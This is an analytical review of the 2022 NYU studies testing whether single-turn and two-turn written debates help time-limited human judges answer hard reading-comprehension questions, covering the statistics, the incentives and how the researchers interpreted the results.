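Practice didn't help much either. Among judges who did at least 50 tasks in a condition, accuracy rose by about four points between the first ten tasks and the last ten, mostly after the first 20. The improvement was similar in all three conditions. Judges were told after each answer whether they were right, so those in PSA could have learned to recognize misleading arguments. If they had, their accuracy should have risen faster than that of judges who saw no arguments.

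### Longer arguments and more snippets

Judges were slightly more likely to choose an option if the argument for it was longer. A plausible option may simply be easier to write about at length, so Parrish and colleagues compared how often judges chose each option in PSA with how often they chose it in P, where nobody saw the argument. Ten additional words raised an option's share of the votes by about 1.2 percentage points. If length had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about once in a thousand times (p = 0.001).

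The number of snippets mattered more. Each additional snippet raised an option's share by 4.2 points in PSA and 2.8 points in PS, again compared with P. If these trends hold across the permitted range, an argument 40 words longer would add about 5 points, and three snippets instead of one would add about 8 in PSA. Both gains are larger than the overall difference between PS and PSA.

Arguments for correct and incorrect options did not differ significantly in length, so a judge swayed by length was responding to something irrelevant. Parrish and colleagues do not report whether correct options came with more snippets, so it is harder to tell whether the snippet count was a useful guide. A correct answer may have more lines in the story that support it, which would make counting snippets a sensible shortcut, but a writer defending the distractor could also fill all three slots.

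The researchers also compared the words used in the arguments. The most common words in arguments for correct options came from the same short list ("earth", "time", "people", "ship" and "planet") whether the argument had persuaded none of its judges or all three. They also found no clear pattern in the words that distinguished correct arguments from incorrect ones, so a judge could not have identified the misleading writer from vocabulary alone.

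### What the judges said about the arguments

After the experiment, the researchers offered a paid survey to the 102 judges who had done at least ten tasks in every condition, and 91 completed it. Fifty-one said they chose to use the arguments, and 21 said they ignored them, either from the beginning or after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers the researchers could not classify. Parrish and colleagues call mistrust a logical and perhaps desirable response, but they had not intended judges to stop using the arguments altogether.

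Judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate in both PS and PSA than judges who did not. In PSA, accuracy did not differ significantly between judges who said they read the arguments and judges who said they ignored them. These comparisons alone do not establish whether reading the snippets or the arguments affected accuracy.

The survey supports this only weakly, because the judges chose what to read. Careful judges may have been more likely to read the snippets and also more likely to answer correctly even without them. One check would be whether the snippet readers also did better in P, which had no snippets, but Parrish and colleagues report this comparison only for PS and PSA.

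There is also a statistical problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for people who write or review scientific papers, warns against comparing two effects by whether each is significant, because effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The comparison between conditions is better evidence because the researchers decided who saw what.

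The survey does help show whether the judges who ignored the arguments could have hidden a benefit to everyone else. Suppose a quarter of PSA judges ignored the arguments and the rest gained 8 points from reading them. Average accuracy would then have been 6 points higher in PSA than in PS, but it was lower. Even if half the judges had ignored the arguments, a benefit of that size would have shown up.

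### How precise the comparison is

Parrish and colleagues found that accuracy was highest in PS and concluded that the arguments had no clear effect, but they do not report a formal test of PSA against PS. A rough calculation can show how large an effect the study might have missed.

If all 1,472 released questions received their three judgments in each condition, there were 4,416 judgments per condition. The standard error measures how far an observed figure typically falls from the true one by chance. For a proportion p based on n independent answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n). That is about 0.67 points for PS and 0.69 for PSA. The standard error of the difference between them is:

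√(0.67² + 0.69²) ≈ 0.96 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed difference. By this calculation, the arguments lowered accuracy by between 1 and 5 points, so the result isn't null.

But the judgments were not independent. The 194 judges gave about 13,200 answers, an average of 68 each, and some judges were better at the task than others. Those who did well with only the passage also tended to do well with everything, with a correlation of 0.43 (0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one). Questions also varied in difficulty, so if one judge got a question wrong, the next was more likely to get it wrong too. Each story supplied about 13 questions, so a confusing story could affect all of them.

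Ignoring this kind of grouping usually makes a result look more precise than it is. When Miller corrected for it in language models' scores on reading-comprehension tests, the standard error rose by 10% on one test and roughly tripled on another.

However, judges answered the same questions in every condition, so a question that is hard in both PS and PSA lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. Miller recommends comparing scores question by question for this reason. Differences between judges cancel out less, because a judge's accuracy in PS was only weakly correlated with the same judge's accuracy in PSA (0.15).

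Without redoing the analysis judgment by judgment, we can only try several values. The table uses the estimated overall accuracies and shows the 95% intervals in percentage points.

| Standard error of the difference | Effect of snippets (PS minus P) | Effect of arguments (PSA minus PS) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 point (independent answers) | +4 to +8 | −5 to −1 |
| Twice as large | +2 to +10 | −6 to +1 |
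| Three times as large | just above 0 to +12 | −8 to +3 |

Even on the widest interval, the arguments are unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than about 3 points, out of a possible 17 to 22. The benefit of the snippets is more certain, although it barely holds under the most pessimistic assumption. Parrish and colleagues treated that benefit as established when they planned the two-turn study, and left out the condition without snippets.

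Whether we can conclude that the arguments did harm depends on which row is closest to the truth. The harm would be statistically significant if the answers were independent, but not if the standard error were twice as large. The data are therefore more informative about how much the arguments could have helped than about how much they could have hurt.

A null result alone would not rule out a large benefit. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends confidence intervals and equivalence tests to investigate whether a meaningful effect is absent. An equivalence test checks whether any remaining difference is too small to matter in practice (*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*).

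If a gain of less than five points would not justify paying two writers, the single-turn study is good evidence that these arguments were not worth having. It can't show that the arguments made no difference, because the more cautious intervals also include a loss of six points.

The differences between the groups of questions are much less certain. The loss with arguments was 4.6 points when only the full readers had found the distractor tempting, compared with 1.6 points when both groups of readers had. Even if answers were independent and the two smaller groups of questions were equal in size, that 3-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

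### A narrower result than the title

The title *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* is broader than these numbers support. The written explanations did not help judges who already had the snippets and could search the story. But if choosing the evidence counts as part of debating, debate as a whole helped a little, because PSA judges were more accurate than P judges in every group of questions.

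These results also do not measure how useful the arguments would be to someone who could not open the story. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges saw only what the debaters revealed but could question them over several rounds, and their accuracy was 84%. The 13-point difference between the two studies cannot be attributed to any one change because so many things changed at once.

Later summaries are sometimes more careful than the title. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe both 2022 studies as showing that short debates "without full information access" fail to improve accuracy. "Short" is a useful qualification, but "without full information access" could mislead if it refers to the judges, who had the full passage on screen and lacked only the time to read it.

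Parrish and colleagues claim less in the body of the paper. They write that the negative result may be specific to their setup and that the study is "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. They still think explanations are likely to help people with some tasks. The judges' mistrust made them wonder whether a method that deliberately shows people misleading arguments is misguided. They answer that question-answering systems already mislead people, and that this may be more harmful when nobody has warned the user.

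The day after the paper appeared, *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) called it an early write-up and said the snippets "did help a bit". Bowman took the result as only "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. In the comments, Bowman added that single-turn debate would need an extremely careful judge, and that a person working against a time limit is not careful enough. Bowman thought debate over several turns would probably be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence its course.

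Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, replied to Bowman that debates with several turns could probably handle these questions, though the debates might have to become quite complicated. If they could not, Christiano wrote, it would be "a pretty significant update" about debate or about human reasoning. Bowman's group had already chosen debates with rebuttals from both sides as its next step.

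## The two-turn study: counter-arguments, confidence and abstention

In the 2018 proposal, a judge learns most from the replies. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation, in which Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look better. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks, which makes Bali look better again. The debate should end only when neither side can say anything more that would change the judge's mind.

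In the single-turn study, each side wrote only an opening statement, without seeing the other's. The NYU group then let each side rebut the other's statement in October 2022, as a quick check on whether longer debates about these stories would be worth running.

### Why another round should help

Irving and colleagues argue for more rounds by analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems take to solve. They replace the judge with a program, H, that can make only quick checks, and work out which questions it can settle after debates of different lengths. In the table, q is the question, x is a statement by Alice and y is Bob's reply. The symbol ∃x means "there is a statement x" and ∀y means "for every reply y".

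| Statements in the debate | Alice wins if | Class of questions H can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows with the size of q | the same pattern, continued | PSPACE |

With no statements, H can settle only the questions it can answer by itself. With one statement, H can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check once supplied. With two, Alice needs a statement that no reply from Bob can defeat. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that each added statement lets H settle some harder questions.

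The order of the statements matters because Bob chooses y after reading x and can target any flaws in it. A writer in the single-turn study needed an argument that would hold up whatever the other side wrote.

A good reply can also save the judge a lot of reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a procedure called cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that does not follow from the others. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks only that step. For a calculation with s steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

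A counter-argument could help a judge in a hurry by pointing to the one sentence in the story that matters. But the proof assumes that debaters are perfect and that every wrong argument contains a step the judge can recognize as wrong, which may not be true of a selective reading of a character's mood.

An earlier model gives less reason to expect much from a single extra round. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study debates in which the two sides take turns revealing true facts to a judge who updates correctly on each one, which resembles a debate with genuine snippets. The truth wins when each side can reveal as many facts as the answer depends on, because the honest side can then reveal everything relevant by itself. If the answer depends on even one more fact, the outcome can be as wrong as possible in the worst case. An extra round might therefore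 be enough for the truth to win, or it might still leave the debate too short to help.

Kovařík and Carey also describe misleading arguments that are quick to make but take several rounds to rebut. A debater who knows the opponent cannot respond can "get away with making much bolder claims". The honest side can use a round of counter-arguments to answer a misleading claim, but its opponent can use the same round to make a new one that nobody will answer. In the vacation debate, a judge who stopped after Alice's point about the passport would have picked the wrong destination.

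### New writers for the old arguments

Parrish and colleagues reused the stories, questions and first arguments from the single-turn study and hired new writers through Upwork to attack those arguments. Thirty-two people applied. The researchers invited 15 to a paid trial, and 14 completed it by writing 15 counter-arguments about one passage. Two graders scored each counter-argument from 1 to 5 on how convincing it was, how useful its snippets were and how well it addressed the original argument. To get full marks for addressing the argument, a writer had to identify a relevant flaw and give evidence against it.

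The paper gives the number of people the team hired as ten in the main text and twelve in the appendix. Perhaps two dropped out, but the researchers do not explain the difference.

Writers worked on sets of six passages, each with 10 to 14 questions. They saw both options, both first arguments and all the snippets, then wrote a counter-argument to one side. They could add their own snippets. They were told to respond to the argument in front of them rather than just make a new case for their own side. To prevent mix-ups, everyone argued against option A in the first half of the questions and option B in the second half.

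The people who wrote the first arguments never replied to the criticism, so nobody defended those arguments. Irving and colleagues had considered using a different agent for every statement, because a new agent has no reason to defend an earlier agent's lie or mistake. In their version, however, the judge decides who won each pair of statements. The new writers in this study earned a bonus when the judge chose their side's answer, so they still profited if a misleading first argument had persuaded the judge.

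The bonus was $0.20 for each judge who chose the correct option when the writer was defending it. A writer defending the distractor received $0.75 for each judge who chose it or abstained. If a judge picks the correct option with probability p, the two expected bonuses are equal when:

0.20p = 0.75(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.79

As in the single-turn study, defending the distractor paid more unless judges were very accurate. But in this study, a writer defending the distractor earned as much for leaving the judge undecided as for convincing them. Bonuses depended on the votes of pilot judges who had been able to open the story, so the argument had to at least leave judges in doubt even when they could check it against the text. Bonuses averaged $7.20 per passage on top of the basic $18, and writers earned about $20 an hour after fees.

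### One exchange, and how good the others were

In the correct option for the question about the alien ship, the unharmed passengers go to the ship's master, and in the distractor they go to bounty hunters. The first argument for the distractor was mostly guesswork. The machine that runs the ship mentions masters who want the passengers undamaged, and the writer reasoned that bounty hunters would typically require this.

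In reply, the counter-argument quoted the machine telling the passengers that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". This is a proper refutation because it answers a guess about what the masters want with a direct statement from the story.

The opposing writer began by calling the argument for the correct option deceptive, and said it had failed to show the ill intent of the masters, who were "likely bounty hunters from context clues". The supporting snippets were "The end of the line" and "like rabbits in a snare!" Nobody had a chance to point out that these suggest the passengers are trapped, but not that bounty hunters trapped them.

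A judge who read all four texts had good reason to choose the correct option. But the first argument for that option had already noted that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who could search the story could quickly confirm this, and may not have needed the quotation about the masters' wishes, though it was good evidence.

Parrish and colleagues gave each first argument and counter-argument about four of the passages a score out of ten. They based the score on whether a more convincing text was possible, to avoid penalizing writers simply for having to defend a wrong answer.

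| | Supports the correct option | Supports the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| First argument | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Counter-argument | 7.9 | 7.1 |

All four averages are above 7, so poor effort seems unlikely to explain the null result. The gap between the two sides is also wider for counter-arguments. This fits the 2018 claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but it could have other causes. Parrish and colleagues point out that there are more ways to mislead than to be accurate, so raters can more easily think of a different misleading argument and mark the writer down. The two raters' scores for a counter-argument typically differed by 1.3 points when it supported the correct option and by 1.8 when it supported the distractor.

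The researchers also worried that the bonuses might tempt people to write a better first argument for their own side instead of a reply. But 90% of the counter-arguments for correct options and 85% of those for distractors clearly responded to the argument they were supposed to attack. The rating was yes-or-no, and a writer can respond to an argument without refuting it, as the reply about the rabbits shows.

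### Better judges with more time

The single-turn judges had been Mechanical Turk workers with 90 seconds per question. For the two-turn study, the team recruited judges on Upwork, mainly so that people would finish whole batches of tasks. The 144 applicants each wrote two short paragraphs, one on whether logic or evidence was more helpful for assessing an argument and one telling a persuasive story about their favorite fruit. The researchers rated 56 of them as strong candidates and hired 32, preferring people who had worked as teachers, writers or lawyers.

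In a pilot, these 32 judges made three judgments per question. They made the first after seeing either the opening arguments and snippets or the snippets alone, and the second after seeing the counter-arguments. They had no time limit for these two judgments and no access to the passage. They then had up to five minutes with the full passage before making the third.

The pilot was the only part of either 2022 study in which judges had to rely entirely on what the writers gave them, so it could have shown whether arguments help someone who can't read the story. Parrish and colleagues report how long these judgments took but not how accurate they were.

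The 16 judges who did best on the third judgment went on to the main experiment. In the pilot, they had spent a median of 73 seconds on the first judgment, 56 on the second and 117 on the third. Three quarters of the time, they had needed no more than 101 seconds for the opening material and 195 for the passage. These add up to just under five minutes, which became the time limit for each judgment in the main experiment.

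In the two-turn study, judges read the question and options, started the timer, and then saw the passage with either the snippets alone (PS) or the snippets and arguments (PSA). No judge worked with the passage alone. After making a first judgment, judges received the material from the second round and had another five minutes to judge again. In PS, the only new material seems to have been the snippets that the new writers attached to their counter-arguments.

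Asking for a judgment both before and after the counter-arguments also tests for a possible failure that Irving and colleagues had listed. If the judge still switches sides after each new statement at the end of a debate, the debate is not settling the question.

The longer time limit made it easier for judges to check the writers' claims, but it also greatly narrowed the expertise gap. Judges had up to ten minutes, instead of 90 seconds, with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

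### Paying judges to admit doubt

When mistakes have serious consequences, a judge who knows when to abstain is more useful than one who always guesses. Parrish and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two options with a seven-position slider. The slider started in the middle, which meant abstaining, and had three positions on each side for choosing an option with slight, moderate or full confidence.

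The bonus depended on both the answer and the confidence. The team began with what it called the "simple" scheme and later switched to one that gave judges more reason to abstain. Parrish and colleagues list the payments for both:

| Judge's response | Simple | Encourage abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, full confidence | +$0.60 | +$0.45 |
| Correct, moderate confidence | +$0.45 | +$0.40 |
| Correct, slight confidence | +$0.30 | +$0.35 |
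| Abstain | +$0.15 | +$0.20 |
| Wrong, slight confidence | −$0.05 | −$0.17 |
| Wrong, moderate confidence | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Wrong, full confidence | −$0.60 | −$0.55 |

These payments determine how sure a judge should be before answering. Suppose that a judge's preferred option has a probability p of being correct. Under the simple scheme, choosing it with slight confidence earns 0.30p − 0.05(1 − p) dollars on average, while abstaining always earns 0.15. The two are equal when:

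0.30p − 0.05(1 − p) = 0.15, so 0.35p = 0.20 and p ≈ 0.57

Moving from moderate to full confidence adds $0.15 if the judge is right and costs another $0.30 if the judge is wrong. It pays off when:

0.15p > 0.30(1 − p), so p > 0.67

The same calculations for the other payments give the best response at each level of certainty:

| Best response | Simple | Encourage abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | below 57% | below 71% |
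| Slight confidence | 57% to 63% | 71% to 76% |
| Moderate confidence | 63% to 67% | 76% to 81% |
| Full confidence | above 67% | above 81% |

Parrish and colleagues put the thresholds for answering at 60% and 75%, and for full confidence at 70% and 85%. They calculated expected bonuses only at steps of five percentage points, so each figure is the first step at which that response had the highest expected bonus.

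The team changed the payments because judges were more confident than it had expected. The simple scheme may have encouraged some of this confidence, since a judge who was 70% sure maximized the expected bonus by moving the slider all the way to one end. Judges were right about 80% of the time when they answered, so reporting high confidence was often sensible even for a judge who had some doubt.

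In a survey after the pilot, several of the 28 judges who responded gave other reasons for not abstaining. They said they disliked appearing indecisive or thought the task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. When the researchers introduced the new payments, they also told the judges that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task, and that they would not disqualify anyone for abstaining often.

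Any difference between the two schemes could therefore come from the payments, the instructions or the reassurance. It could also come from practice, since the judges worked under the simple scheme first. The new scheme put only modest financial pressure on judges to abstain. A judge who was 65% sure would lose only about three cents on average by answering with slight confidence instead of abstaining.

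### Results with and without the arguments

The table gives the percentage of judgments that were correct, incorrect or abstentions. The last column gives accuracy excluding abstentions.

| Payment scheme | Condition | Judgment | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | PS | First | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 81.4 |
| Simple | PS | Second | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81.0 |
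| Simple | PSA | First | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 | 78.1 |
| Simple | PSA | Second | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 77.7 |
| Encourage abstaining | PS | First | 63.3 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 82.2 |
| Encourage abstaining | PS | Second | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83.0 |
| Encourage abstaining | PSA | First | 60.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 82.0 |
| Encourage abstaining | PSA | Second | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 82.9 |

Under the simple scheme, judges who had read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. With only the snippets, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. Among the questions they answered, accuracy was about 78% with the arguments and 81% without them. When the researchers encouraged abstaining, accuracy was about 83% with or without the arguments.

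A similar gap had appeared in the single-turn study, where the arguments lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Counting each abstention as half a correct answer, as if the judge had guessed, allows a rough comparison of the two studies. At the first judgment under the simple scheme, this gives about 79% for PS and 76% for PSA, compared with 73% and 71% in the single-turn study. Better judges and longer time limits may have raised accuracy in both conditions, but they did not make the arguments more useful.

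The counter-arguments alone seem to have helped little, because judges who read no arguments improved almost as much between their first and second judgments. When the researchers encouraged abstaining, the share of correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% among judges who read the counter-arguments, and from 63.3% to 66.7% among those who read no arguments. Wrong answers did not increase in either group.

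The improvement could come from the extra five minutes both groups had with the story or from the new snippets they probably saw. If we subtract the change in PS from the change in PSA, the counter-arguments raised the share of correct answers by 0.7 points under this scheme and lowered it by 0.6 points under the simple one. They changed accuracy on answered questions by 0.2 points or less under both schemes.

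The overall rates also changed little between judgments, so the debates look settled by the standard Irving and colleagues suggested. However, Parrish and colleagues do not report how many individual judgments changed, and judges who switched to the right answer could have cancelled out others who switched to the wrong one.

Under the simple payment scheme, judges with arguments were more often wrong with full confidence on the slider, and less often right with full confidence, than judges without them. When the researchers encouraged abstaining, the arguments made both outcomes slightly less common. Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may be more harmful when little is at stake and have no effect when the stakes are higher. But the analysis found no reliable interaction between the arguments and the payment scheme, and the stakes differed by only a few cents per question, so another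 study would have to test this idea.

In the survey, many judges said they relied on the snippets, mainly to rule out an option. Several also said they chose the option with the more detailed answers. Detail is a poor guide if the writer on the wrong side can supply just as much of it.

### What thirteen judges can show

Parrish and colleagues used a repeated-measures analysis of variance to test whether average results differed by more than chance variation would explain. This method compares each judge's results in one condition with the same judge's results in another. The analysis covered three factors: whether judges saw arguments, whether the judgment was the first or second, and which payment scheme applied. With abstentions removed, none of the three had a significant effect on accuracy, and there were no significant interactions between them.

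The arguments and counter-arguments had no significant effect on the slider ratings either, but the payment scheme did affect how judges used the slider (F(1, 12) = 13.2, p < 0.01). The F statistic compares the size of an effect with how much that effect varies between judges.

For a factor with two levels, the second number in brackets is one less than the number of people in the analysis, so the 12 suggests there were 13 judges. Sixteen had qualified, and the paper does not explain what happened to the other three.

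With 13 people, a real effect can easily go undetected. Suppose we calculate the difference between each judge's accuracy with and without arguments, and that these differences have a standard deviation of s. A 95% confidence interval for the average difference then extends on either side by:

2.18 × s/√13 ≈ 0.60s

Parrish and colleagues do not report s, but we can estimate how large it might be. If a judge is right 80% of the time and answers 50 questions in each condition, chance alone makes s about 8 points. Real differences in how judges respond to arguments would make it larger. The table uses two possible values of s and the accuracy gaps at the second judgment.

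| Standard deviation of the judges' differences | Simple scheme (observed gap −3.3) | Encourage abstaining (observed gap about 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | −8 to +2 | −5 to +5 |
| 15 points | −12 to +6 | −9 to +9 |

People who read the whole story would probably get 90 to 95% right, so the judges had roughly 10 to 15 points to gain. If s was about 8, the arguments are unlikely to have provided more than about half of that gain. If s was 15, they could have provided most of it under the second scheme without the study detecting it. The possible harm is just as uncertain. According to the paper's introduction, accuracy gets slightly worse with arguments when there is little reason to abstain, but according to the results section, this difference is not statistically significant.

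The title, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, sounds more certain than an experiment with 13 judges can justify. The single-turn study, with 194 judges, is stronger evidence that the first arguments did not help. The two-turn study suggests that carelessness and lack of time do not fully explain that result, since careful judges with several minutes showed no benefit either.

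These intervals may understate the precision of the comparison between the first and second judgments. The same judge answered the same question minutes apart, so differences in skill and difficulty largely cancel out. But people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given, which could have hidden some of the benefit of a good rebuttal.

People sometimes change their minds after committing to an answer. In 2026, Carro and colleagues ran five experiments in which 507 people chose an answer and rated their confidence before and after a debate. When each debate had a single judge, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Those judges had no story to search and gave their first answer before reading any arguments, so they could learn much more from a debate than someone who had already spent several minutes with the evidence could learn from a counter-argument.

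## Why the arguments gave judges no benefit

The judges in both 2022 studies could open and search the story, so they may not have needed anyone to argue about it. If that is why the arguments didn't help, the snippets should have helped more, because a snippet directs the judge to a particular place in the story, while an argument is mostly commentary on what is there. In the single-turn study, the snippets raised accuracy and the arguments did not, which fits this explanation.

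A recent experiment suggests that people strongly prefer evidence they can read for themselves. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), people checked factual claims with an AI system that gave a verdict, a certainty score and two source documents. In early trials, people often read the documents and ignored the system's verdicts and explanations. The researchers therefore changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the system's verdict, and added a five-minute limit. Even then, the 208 participants in the main experiment reported using the documents more often than anything else. People who saw a written explanation accepted the verdict about as often as people who did not, whether the verdict was right or wrong.

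The explanations led participants to check less. Of those who had an explanation, 55 to 57% opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. The arguments may have had a similar effect in the single-turn study, where judges who received them spent hardly any longer on a question than judges who did not.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A snippet that links to the right paragraph does this well for a factual question. An argument that Si Pond "feels humbled" in a hotel bar gives the judge another claim to check but no quick way to check it.

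Access to the story can't fully explain why the arguments didn't help. Judges with the passage and snippets still made many mistakes that good arguments could have corrected, but the arguments they read did not reduce the number of mistakes overall. Taking the story away would test the effect of access directly, but neither 2022 paper reports how accurate judges were without it.

### Misleading claims that nobody challenged

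In the single-turn study, a writer could quote half a sentence without risk that the other side would supply the rest. The two-turn study let each side attack what the other had written, but judges did no better, which suggests that the lack of rebuttals was not why the single-turn arguments failed.

The two-turn result is evidence that adding one written reply is not enough to help judges. It is much weaker evidence about whether letting judges ask questions would help, because these judges could not ask any. The misleading side also got a reply, so the extra round did not necessarily favour the honest side.

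There is some evidence that questioning helps people catch errors. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language, after chatting with a language model. Each person got four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it beforehand. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which the person reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer by asking in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model simply argued for the correct answer this time.

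Dishonest debaters can sometimes evade questions, however. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 on how non-experts can get correct answers from experts. The team's early free-form debates about physics problems worked poorly even with smart, motivated judges. A dishonest player could avoid an awkward question by calling it ambiguous and steering attention elsewhere. So the 2022 writers might still have misled judges often, even if the judges had been able to question them.

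### More time and more careful judges

The 90-second limit was tight. At the pace of the best judges in the two-turn pilot, who had no time limit for the opening material, a single-turn judge would have had about 17 seconds left to search the story.

But the single-turn pilots provided no evidence that a longer time limit made the arguments more useful. The five-minute limit in the two-turn study was a much bigger change, and the arguments still didn't help. Time was not the only obstacle, though it could have been one of several, in which case removing it alone would achieve little.

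Bowman thought single-turn debate needed an extremely careful judge. A careless judge might choose whichever argument sounds better, or miss a quotation that does not support its claim. If so, more careful judges should benefit more from the arguments. But the single-turn pilot judges, chosen with a harder reading test, did hardly any better with arguments than the main judges. The two-turn judges did better still, with or without the arguments.

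Parrish and colleagues may have selected judges for the wrong skill. They kept the pilot judges who were most accurate after seeing the passage, which favours people who are good at finding things in a story, but such people can still be poor at spotting a slanted argument. In the survey, judges mostly described general strategies, such as asking which argument "made the most sense" and watching for logical inconsistencies, and a skilled writer can make a wrong answer pass both checks.

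We therefore can't rule out that judges trained to critique arguments would have benefited from the debates. But the reading tests, catch trials and bonuses make inattention an unlikely explanation.

### Distrust of both sides

A judge could work out that at least one of the two arguments was misleading. When a commenter asked whether participants had been told the arguments were high-quality, Bowman replied that the basic setup presumably made the deception clear. Parrish and colleagues suggest that some judges may have begun to doubt their own intuitions after a convincing argument misled them, and to rely only on what they could find in the passage.

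Judges probably did not miss out on a real benefit by distrusting the arguments. Fewer than a quarter ignored the arguments, and judges who said they used them were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them. Many judges must also have paid some attention to the arguments, because longer ones won more votes.

It helps to ask how much a judge ought to learn from a pair of arguments. By Bayes' rule, a judge deciding between options A and B should update like this:

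odds on A after reading = odds on A before × (chance of seeing these arguments if A is correct ÷ chance of seeing them if B is correct)

If skilled writers can produce equally convincing arguments for the right and wrong answers, a judge loses nothing by ignoring them. The arguments in these studies may have been close to that, since the researchers who rated them scored the two sides almost equally. The judges' distrust may have been a sensible response to uninformative arguments, in which case it did not cause debate's failure to help.

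### Subtext and scattered clues

Beth Barnes, who had worked on the OpenAI debates, had also tried debates about a short story. In a comment on Bowman's post, she reported that her group did not expect debate to work robustly for the story. The questions were often about whether the text implied something that it never stated. Readers get an impression of this from the style, the word choice and their expectations about what such a story is likely to mean. Debaters often could not tell what had given them the impression, so they couldn't show it to a judge.

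Barnes described another difficulty, which arises when the evidence is spread across many quotations that each prove very little. The honest debater has to estimate how much each one proves, then persuade the judge that there are, say, ten of them and that they add up instead of repeating the same point.

A small calculation shows what this could do to a judge who sees only three snippets from each side. Suppose the story contains ten independent clues for the correct option and three for the distractor, and that each clue multiplies the odds on its option by 1.3. Someone who starts undecided and reads the whole story ends up with odds of:

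1.3¹⁰ ÷ 1.3³ = 1.3⁷ ≈ 6.3 to 1

This reader is about 86% sure of the correct option. The judge sees three clues on each side, which cancel out, so the judge is still at 50%. The honest writer can say that there are seven more clues, but the dishonest writer can make the same claim, and the judge would have to read the story to check either one.

Parrish and colleagues noticed something similar when they rated the arguments. When one option was clearly true and the other false, the writer defending the false one was at a strong disadvantage. On questions of interpretation, such as one about a story's mood, the arguments were more evenly matched, and several raters thought the answer might be somewhat debatable. Both options could be right, with one better or more complete. Parrish and colleagues suspect that these questions make multiple-choice reading comprehension especially difficult for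 debate.

One commenter on the forum asked whether a question with high-quality arguments for several answers was a bad question. Bowman answered that one argument was usually quite misleading, and that people without a time limit got about 90% of the questions right. A story can contain enough evidence to answer a question even if 85 words and three quotations are not enough for someone who hasn't read the whole story.

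This account leads to a clear prediction, that arguments should help on questions of fact and fail on questions of interpretation. Neither 2022 paper reports accuracy by type of question, but a rough check is possible. In the sample that QuALITY's creators classified, about 30% of the hard questions called for an interpretation. If arguments had raised accuracy by 8 points on all the others and done nothing on these, the overall gain would have been:

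0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6 points

Even a cautious reading of the single-turn results allows a gain of only about 3 points. The observed loss of about 2 points would require the arguments to have lowered accuracy on the interpretation questions by about 25 points, which is hard to believe. Many questions about causes and descriptions also depend on inference, so the share of questions affected could be well above 30%. Still, the arguments probably failed on a fair number of factual questions too.

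Barnes did not think subtext was the main problem in the NYU study either. She guessed that the debates were too shallow.

### What the researchers made of the result

The forum discussion took place in April 2022, when only the single-turn results were out. Bowman called these results a very slight update and wrote that they probably shouldn't change anyone's view of debate unless that person was interested in "this exact constrained/trivial application of it".

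Christiano was pleased to have a task on which the simplest kind of debate failed. Christiano wrote that researchers needed tasks that called for more sophisticated methods, and that this dataset produced "pretty crisp failures" on problems that were almost within reach of the models of the day. Christiano expected longer debates to handle these questions and thought it would be significant if they failed, but allowed that some other method might be easier.

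Bowman, replying to Barnes, set a less demanding standard for debate. The group had already accepted that debate would fail on some questions. It wanted to know whether there were large families of questions on which debate usually worked, and whether debate "tends to fail gracefully", meaning that every outcome was either correct or a draw.

The abstentions in the two-turn study partly answer the question about graceful failure. Even when the researchers encouraged abstaining, judges answered wrongly between 13 and 14% of the time, with or without the arguments, so many failures were still wrong answers instead of draws.

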